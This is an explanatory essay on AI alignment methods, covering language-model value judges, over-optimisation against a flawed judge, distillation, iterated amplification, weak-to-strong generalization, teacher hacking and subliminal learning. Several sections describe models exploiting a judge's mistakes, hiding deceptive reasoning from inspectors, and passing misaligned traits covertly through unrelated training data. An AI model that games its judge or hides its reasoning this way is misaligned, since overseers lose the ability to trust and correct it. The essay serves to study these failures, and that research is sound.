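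The example also suggests a limited answer to the problem of knowledge. Byrnes points out that a physicist might try to live up to a cartoon character or a religious figure who knows nothing about string theory. Such a judge can't evaluate the physics but can still disapprove of faking a result. A commenter worried that nothing would correct an imagined judge who drifted away from what is good. Byrnes offers no plan for building such a system and doesn't know whether the two difficulties he raises can be solved.

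### Whether language models have already solved the problem

By 2023, language models could answer many moral questions about as sensibly as an ordinary person. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that people, and researchers at MIRI in particular, should therefore revise their view of how hard it is to specify human values.

MIRI had used stories to illustrate how a machine might follow an instruction literally. In one, a person wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and a genie throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. In another, Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom fills a cauldron and then floods the room. Barnett thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was already unlikely to make such mistakes. He argued that it gives its judgements openly when people ask for them, so designers could use a later version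 as a function that takes an outcome and returns a verdict roughly as good as a person's. He didn't claim that MIRI had expected AI never to understand human values, and an AI system might understand them but lie about them or keep silent. He accepted that building an agent that acts on the verdicts is a separate problem.

This is an important change for distance objectives because the employer's assistant can consult such a judge about a letter that nobody foresaw, without anyone having to write down what honesty or civility requires. One commenter summarized Barnett's position by saying that the instruction "ask GPT what's good" is very short, however complicated the values behind the answer are.

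Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the difficulty was getting values into the system's preferences so that it acts on them, which the complexity of values makes harder. Better predictions would not solve that problem, he argued, just as smoother ball bearings would not make a perpetual motion machine work. Barnett answered that he had never said Yudkowsky expected systems to have trouble with prediction. Another reader asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them, given how little people understand its inner workings.

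Nate Soares of MIRI made a different objection that bears more directly on the judge. He thought the hard part of specifying values was to single out something that stays good when a powerful system optimises for it, and that answering moral questions as well as a person does isn't enough for that. A system could test whether it should produce good results or results that people rate highly by constructing an example that looks good but isn't, and seeing how people rate it. Barnett asked what ordinary people can do to specify such a target that language models soon won't be able to. Soares answered that ordinary people can't state it directly either. He said careful people could do so indirectly, by pointing to what they would conclude after long reflection, but he expected small flaws in a model's imitation of that reflection to grow into large differences in the result.

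Some of the disagreement was about what "human values" means. One reader observed that the term can mean the answers people give when asked, or the conclusions they would reach after ideal deliberation. A language model can supply the first much more easily than the second.

Others disagreed about how useful a callable judge is. One critic noted that "phone a stranger and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. A defender of Barnett's view replied that a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a judge built from the same model as the agent could have all the agent's information. That would help with the hidden facts about the storage firm, provided the judge used this information. Another commenter pointed out that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones, so it doesn't make training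 more likely to produce the right one.

Barnett seems right that designers no longer need to write out a value function to get sensible judgements on ordinary cases. Soares's objection is about the cases an optimiser selects, and a judge's record on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how well it will judge those.

### When the assistant searches for the judge's mistakes

A judge's accuracy on randomly chosen drafts is only weak evidence that it will pick a good one from many. Suppose the assistant writes n drafts of a letter and sends the one that the judge scores highest. An ordinary draft's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the judge scores it perfectly. But one draft in 1,000 contains a plausible falsehood, and the judge gives it 1 when its true quality is 0. This judge is right on 99.9% of randomly chosen drafts.

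The chance that none of the n drafts contains a falsehood is 0.999ⁿ, and the best of n ordinary drafts has an average quality of n/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives the average true quality of the letter the assistant sends.

| Drafts | Judge's average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
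| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At first, searching through more drafts mostly turns up better letters, but after about 31 drafts it mostly turns up letters that the judge overrates. The judge's score keeps rising, so someone who watched only the score would think the letters were still improving. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. Training a policy on the judge's scores has a similar effect to choosing from many drafts, because it makes high-scoring answers more common whether or not they deserve their scores.

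Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in Pong. In one test, a program with access to the game's true score replaced the human judges and made all its comparisons at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The judge network had learned from clips of an unskilled agent and gave misleading rewards once the agent's play changed.

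Recent measurements depend on the judge and the method of search. Jiang and colleagues' model learned to exploit a fixed formula for counting keywords. But in Kwa and colleagues' work, the inputs that learned reward models overrated were very unlikely to be written by an ordinary language model. A KL penalty can keep an agent away from such inputs, though it has the same limits as any measure of distance from a base policy.

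Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. In the letter example, the employer would read some of the winning drafts, mark the falsehoods and retrain the judge. If p is the share of drafts that fool the judge, the best number of drafts to search through is about 1/√p. To raise that number tenfold, from about 31 to about 316, the employer has to remove 99% of the judge's mistakes, reducing p from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000.

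She can also correct only the mistakes she recognises. If she never learns that the storage firm sells its customers' data, she will keep marking the proposal as good, and a judge that learns from her will do the same.

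## Having an aligned AI system supply the reference

The employer could rely on an AI system that is already aligned with what she wants and more knowledgeable than she is, instead of correcting a judge herself. This system would supply the right reply to each letter, and the designers would train her assistant to stay close to those replies. In machine learning, the system that supplies the reference is called the *teacher*, and the system being trained is called the *student*. The student's loss is the usual distance objective, with the teacher as the reference policy.

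Nobody has to describe good behaviour, because the teacher can produce a reference action whenever the trainer asks for one. But the proposal looks circular:

1. The teacher must know the desired action wherever the student may act.
2. A teacher that knows this and reports it faithfully is already aligned, and capable enough to do the work.
3. The designers could therefore use the teacher, and the student adds nothing.

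One critic objected to an informal proposal for an AI that would develop moral theories, explain them to people and act only with their approval. The critic wrote that the plan could work only if designers already had an aligned superintelligence, in which case they wouldn't need the plan.

### What a student could add

A student is useful if the teacher is slow or expensive. Suppose each reply takes the teacher an hour and costs £20, while the student takes a second and costs a penny. Getting 5,000 replies from the teacher to train the student would cost £100,000, whereas having the teacher answer all 200,000 of a company's letters would cost £4 million. *Distillation* means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another model or of a slower process, and developers use it largely to save time and money. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and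 colleagues, 2025) lists Gemma 2 and DeepSeek-V3 among the language models trained partly by distillation.

A machine teacher also has an advantage over the employer because it can keep answering questions about the unfamiliar situations the student gets into, as DAgger requires.

Distillation gives the student an objective, but someone still had to align the teacher, so the problem of specifying values moves to the teacher's training. If the teacher has a hidden bias towards one supplier, distillation produces an assistant that is cheaper to run but has the same bias.

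The second premise assumes that the teacher could do the student's whole job. A teacher might instead be reliable only on small questions, such as whether a payment date agrees with the accounts. If small answers can be combined into large ones, no single part of the process needs the student's final ability. Designers can then break the circle by starting with a system much weaker than the one they want. They still have to show that the small answers are trustworthy and that the large answers built from them are too.

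A teacher might also recognise a good reply that it couldn't have written. It then doesn't need to know the desired action in advance, but like any judge, it may miss harm that isn't visible in the proposal.

### Building large answers out of small ones

*Amplification* means combining a person with AI assistants to make a stronger overseer. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned it into a training method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person H receives a question and thinks of subquestions that would help answer it. Copies of a model X answer these, and H combines the answers. X then learns to give the combined answer directly, which is called distillation, and H tackles harder questions with the improved X.

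Suppose an office has 64 clerks. Each passes every letter to one particular colleague, and no two clerks pass letters to the same person. Anna has a letter, and someone asks who will have it after 32 passes. H can look up only one pass at a time.

In the first round, X is useless, so H answers questions about two passes by looking up one pass and then another. X learns to answer such questions by itself. In the second round, H wants to know who will have Anna's letter after four passes. H asks X who will have it after two, and X answers "Ben". H then asks where a letter that starts with Ben will be after two passes, and X answers "Clara". So Clara is the answer for four passes, and X learns to give that answer directly. The number of passes X can handle doubles each round and reaches 32 after five rounds, although H only ever combines two steps.

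This is one of the five tasks in the 2018 experiments, with clerks in place of the numbers in a permutation. The others included finding the shortest path through a network and evaluating a long chain of definitions. Training ran four processes at once:

1. H answers some questions with X's help, and the program records every subquestion and final answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns to predict H's decisions.
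3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains to give those answers directly.

X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. The method consulted H between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, the method used about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training.

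However, H was a hand-written program, and there was a known way to split up every question. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems. The designers must also choose a set of training questions broad enough to include all the subquestions H will ask.

The paper gives a realistic example of how H might compare two designs for a city's transit system. H could ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness splits into how many passengers each design can carry, how often it will break down and which groups it serves badly. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, along with how much weight to give costs in the distant future.

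Suppose X reports that one design saves the average commuter six minutes a day but bypasses a poor district. H has to decide how much the district matters. X learns this judgement from how H combines the answers, without anyone writing down a rule. If H gives the district too little weight, X learns to do that too.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes what this process would approach with unlimited data, model size and training time. A person answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, who consult further copies, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The reference policy can be defined in one line, but nobody could run it. If each person asked three questions and there were ten levels below the first, the tree would contain 88,573 people. It is uncertain whether HCH could do everything designers want.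 For example, Hubinger notes that a tree of people might be unable to reproduce a flash of insight.

### Imitating the overseer or winning its approval

The student in the 2018 experiments learns to imitate the amplified overseer, so its objective is to minimise the distance between its answers and the overseer's. In *approval-based amplification*, the overseer instead scores the student's answers, and the student learns to raise the score.

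Hubinger finds the imitative version easier to reason about because its limit contains only people. The limit of the approval version has models between the people, each trained to get approval from a person who works with an earlier model. Any of these models might get approval for ideas that sound convincing but are worthless. But they might also find good ideas that no person would have had.

The two versions have the same limit, HCH, if the overseer first works out their own answer and then scores the student's answer by its distance from that reference. The student can't persuade the overseer to change the reference, because the overseer fixed it before seeing the student's answer.

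Christiano and the research organisation Ought nonetheless moved from imitation to approval. One of Christiano's worries was that the overseer might become more capable than the student could ever be. Suppose the overseer answers a letter with a subtle legal argument that a small student can't follow. If the student imitates the wording, its argument may look similar but reach the wrong conclusion. A short, correct reply would be more useful but may be further from the reference. The block-stacking robot had the same problem. Christiano thought that getting as close as possible to such an overseer would work badly without a rather sophisticated notion of "close". An overseer who gives approval can score the short reply higher.

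Another participant in the discussion suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers, as an adult does for a child. The overseer could make them harder until the student stopped learning well, then back off and try something else. Nobody replied to this suggestion. William Saunders, who also took part, thought approval made experiments with people easier to run, but he leaned towards imitation wherever possible. He believed the approval version could be safe too, though he had not yet written out the argument.

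### Copies that are not exact

Yudkowsky thought exact imitation was the most promising part of Christiano's approach. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test whether it does only that. The program might also use the computer's memory to send signals to mobile phones, which a test of its solutions wouldn't reveal. An exact copy of an honest programmer would not add a hidden transmitter, so nobody would have to test for one.

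But real copies will be inexact, and Yudkowsky argued that their safety depends on how they are inexact. If the copy is just like the person but slightly less intelligent, it is probably still safe. If the designers know only that the copy's outputs are numerically close to the person's, a clever system could do a lot of damage within the permitted distance. If the designers know only that people can't tell the copy from the person, it could have any fault that people can't detect.

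Yudkowsky also thought that exactly imitating a person takes more ability than the person has. A Go program that plays so much like the historical master Shusaku that scholars can't tell the difference is harder to build than one that beats him. Designers would therefore need an extremely capable system to do the imitating, and they would have to align it first. He concluded that the scheme wouldn't produce an aligned powerful AI unless they already had one.

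Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He wanted a copy's mistakes to make it less competent without making it dangerous. To that end, he hoped to give a smarter overseer enough insight into the student's thinking to notice when an action serves a hidden purpose. He also wanted methods for finding the situations where the student is most likely to behave badly. He thought both problems were hard, and said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either proved impossible.

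Christiano answers the circularity charge with a kind of induction. The process begins with a person and a weak model, and each trusted overseer helps train a slightly more capable successor. No step assumes that the final system already exists, but every step requires solutions to the two problems he hadn't solved.

A commenter on the exchange described a thought experiment he had discussed with Christiano, in which people do their best to help a group of aliens whose values they understand only roughly, and accept correction from them. Christiano thought the people could be useful without causing a catastrophe. The commenter first doubted this, because the people might need to know countless details of alien life. He later found it more plausible, reasoning that there are not many ways to wipe out a civilisation and that they are fairly easy to recognise in advance. He was less sure that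 the people could avoid subtler harms, such as manipulating the aliens by accident.

### Whether good parts make a good whole

Yudkowsky's other main objection was about combining the answers. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and produces sensible Chinese replies by following written rules for handling symbols. Yudkowsky pointed out that this person couldn't order their favourite dish from a Chinese restaurant, because they don't know which symbols do what. Similarly, if thousands of honest people each handle a fragment of a plan that none of them understands, their honesty doesn't affect the plan.

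He gave the example of workers who start out knowing only arithmetic and each work for one day, long enough to learn some algebra. Together they have to invent an advanced method for training neural networks. He saw no way for them to do this except by blindly carrying out the steps of some larger program, whose goals need not be theirs.

Yudkowsky also questioned the comparison with AlphaGo, which improved by learning to predict the results of its own longer searches. The rules of Go determined who won AlphaGo's games. Without a result like that to learn from, a Go network that learns from its own longer deliberation can improve only as far as that deliberation would eventually take it. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he thought people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

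As for the honest workers, Christiano said he had never argued that good parts make a good whole. He thought particular kinds of optimisation make systems misaligned, such as a search for anything that people will approve of. He wanted to start with agents that do no such optimisation and combine them without introducing any. He agreed that a group of aligned agents could still carry out a misaligned search. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people can divide difficult thinking into pieces without losing sight of its purpose, and Christiano hoped to settle this with experiments.

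The example of the clerks supports Christiano's claim that small steps can add up to a large ability, because H finds the right answer without seeing the whole office. But it doesn't settle the question, because H also doesn't need to know what the letters are about or whether anyone should be passing them on.

### How errors add up over generations

Suppose each generation departs from its immediate reference in 1% of decisions, and nobody corrects anything. The share of decisions in which generation n has departed from the original is

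1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Generations | Share that departs from the original |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |

The formula assumes that the rate stays at 1%, that a generation is equally likely to depart whether or not earlier ones did, and that no later error restores the original decision. If the errors are not independent, the total after ten generations can be as high as 10%, if each generation goes wrong on different letters, or as low as 1%, if they all mishandle the same letters, such as those from journalists. If every decision is yes or no, a second error reverses the first, and independent errors give 9.1% instead of 9.6%.

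The weakest assumption is probably that the error rate stays constant. If the teacher has drifted, the student may get letters unlike any it was trained on, and its error rate may then rise.

Errors can accumulate faster when one answer depends on several others. To find the letter after four passes, H needs two correct answers from X, and X must then copy the result correctly, so there are three chances of a mistake. There are seven chances for eight passes and 31 for 32 passes. If each chance independently has a 1% probability of producing an error, about 27% of the answers for 32 passes would be wrong.

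In the 2018 experiments, X kept training at every level, so early mistakes didn't have to persist. The program that played H also returned a question mark when the answers it received were inconsistent. Christiano and colleagues still found that H working with X was slightly less accurate at each level than X alone at the level below.

Correction reduces the drift. If someone catches and fixes half of each generation's errors, the share after ten generations falls from 9.6% to 4.9%. Hubinger describes a scheme in which a person uses the previous model to help inspect each new one for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. The inspection may fail if the new model is more capable than its inspectors or can hide its reasoning from them.

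The percentages also don't show how bad the errors are. A tenth of the letters might have a different greeting, or they might enclose the company's accounts.

### A student that does better than its teacher

Premise 1 requires the teacher to be right wherever the student acts, but a student may sometimes be right where its teacher is wrong. Burns and colleagues tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by having weaker models supervise stronger ones, much as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual design:

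1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the small model's labels, including the wrong ones. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the model trained on correct labels 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so its PGR would be zero. Zero distance from the reference is therefore the wrong target here. Burns and colleagues added a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, which improved accuracy on most of their 22 language tasks.

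A possible explanation is that the large model already has the relevant ability from its earlier training, and the weak labels only indicate which ability to use. A model that can already tell a complaint from an invoice may learn this distinction more easily than a weak teacher's scattered mistakes. But if the mistakes follow a simple pattern, such as approving every cheap storage firm, the model may learn that pattern instead.

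Later theory supports a cautious version of the claim. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. If the teacher's divergence from the truth is 0.30 nats and the student's divergence from the teacher is 0.10, the student's divergence from the truth is at most 0.20. According to the paper, training the student for too long can also make it overfit the weak labels.

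*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) varied the teacher's strength on a set of vision tasks and found that the PGR fell steadily as the gap between teacher and student grew. This is discouraging for people who hope to supervise a system far more capable than they are. *EnsemW2S* (2024) tries to compensate by combining several weak teachers into a stronger one, and reports significant improvements.

In all this work, the researchers had the correct labels and could check which answers were right. But when the assistant and its teacher disagree about a letter, the employer may have no way to tell whether the assistant has improved on the teacher's judgment or made a mistake.

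An AI system could also help by doing alignment research instead of supplying reference actions. Hubinger counts it in a proposal's favour if the resulting system could assist with later alignment research. Such a system wouldn't need to know the right reply to any letter, since its task would be to find better ways of training other systems. Weak-to-strong experiments are a convenient test, because a program can compute the PGR of every method the AI suggests. A high PGR would show that the AI can improve a score people know how to measure, but not that the method works where there are no correct labels, or that the AI's other research is honest.

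### A student that exploits its teacher's faults

A student can also get closer to its teacher while getting further from what the designers want. Tiapkin and colleagues call this *teacher hacking*. Normally nobody can measure it, because nobody has the ideal policy that the teacher approximates. The researchers therefore used a third language model, the *oracle*, as the ideal. They trained a teacher on the oracle's outputs, trained a smaller student on the teacher's, and measured the student's KL divergence from both the teacher and the oracle. In one test, they used the language model T5-large as the teacher and the smaller T5-base as the student, with the task of summarising news articles.

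When the student trained for up to 50 passes over a fixed set of the teacher's answers, its divergence from the teacher kept falling, but its divergence from the oracle fell at first and then rose. This rise didn't appear with one to three passes, or when the teacher or the student wrote new answers throughout training.

The variety of the data mattered. When the researchers kept the number of answers the same but used only a half or a fifth of the prompts, the student's divergence from the teacher hardly changed, but its divergence from the oracle grew. Collecting two or three answers to every prompt helped. Students trained on fixed data also departed from the steady rate of improvement seen with new data, so designers who have no oracle could treat this as a warning.

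Training on fresh data doesn't always prevent failure. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies students that write their own answers during training while a teacher scores them. The researchers sorted a student's initial answers into ten groups by the teacher's scores. In one pairing of teacher and student, high-scoring answers were more often correct. In another, the teacher gave high scores to rare defective answers, training made these more common, and the student collapsed. Replacing the teacher with larger models from the same family led to similar failures.

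A student can fall short without exploiting anything. If the teacher doesn't understand part of the task, a student that copies it perfectly won't either. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) shows that, in this case, the student's distance from the teacher can keep shrinking while its true error stops falling.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Designers who distrust a teacher might use it only for harmless tasks and inspect everything it produces. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that these precautions may not be enough. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a language model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removes anything that isn't a number or a separator. The researchers then train a second copy of the original model on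 the lists, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy sometimes chooses cats. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning* and found that misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way.

They also proved a theorem that explains how this is possible. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step Δ that strengthens some trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the number task change with its parameters. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

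η JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · η JᵀJΔ = η ‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. So the student's step strengthens the trait or, at worst, leaves it unchanged, even though the data have nothing to do with the trait.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its output on the number task is a + 2b, while its liking for cats is 3a + b. Training the teacher to like cats raises a by 0.3 and b by 0.1, which raises its liking by 1 and its number output by 0.5. The student is trained only on the number output, which is 0.5 below the teacher's. Training to reduce this gap raises the student's a by 0.05 and b by 0.10, which also raises its liking for cats by 0.25.

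The student has to start from the same model as the teacher. In another model, the number output might also be a + 2b, but the liking for cats might be 3a − 2b. The same correction would then *lower* the liking by 0.05.

The theorem covers only the first small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees nothing once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tested longer training on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and concluded that the overlap persists and contributes to the transfer. According to *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the effect weakens if the student sees few outputs compared with the number of internal features in the network.

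Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that in language models the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activations in a nearly constant direction, and that training on the numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. When they added it to a model that had no instruction, that model's numbers transmitted the trait. Directions extracted from one model were much less useful for predicting another model's numbers, which fits the need for a shared starting point. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 30 students moved on average 26% of the way along their teachers' directions.

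The numbers seem to carry the trait in a very fragile form. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers in each answer or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains an add-on instead of all the model's weights. In one test, the chance that an answer mentioned wolves was 8.9% before training. It rose to 20.8% with a small add-on and 50.4% with a medium one, but only to 10.3% with a very large one. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared, and Blank and colleagues found the same.

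The setting also matters. Nief and colleagues measured a rate of 97.9% when they trained and tested a model with the same standing instruction, and 0.9% when they tested that model with a different instruction.

These results suggest that subliminal learning is an unreliable way for misalignment to spread, at least in open models. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains that result too.

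Designers can also avoid the effect by choosing a teacher and a student that started from different models. This is difficult in iterated amplification because the overseer contains copies of the student. In the 2018 experiments, those copies used an average of the student's recent weights.
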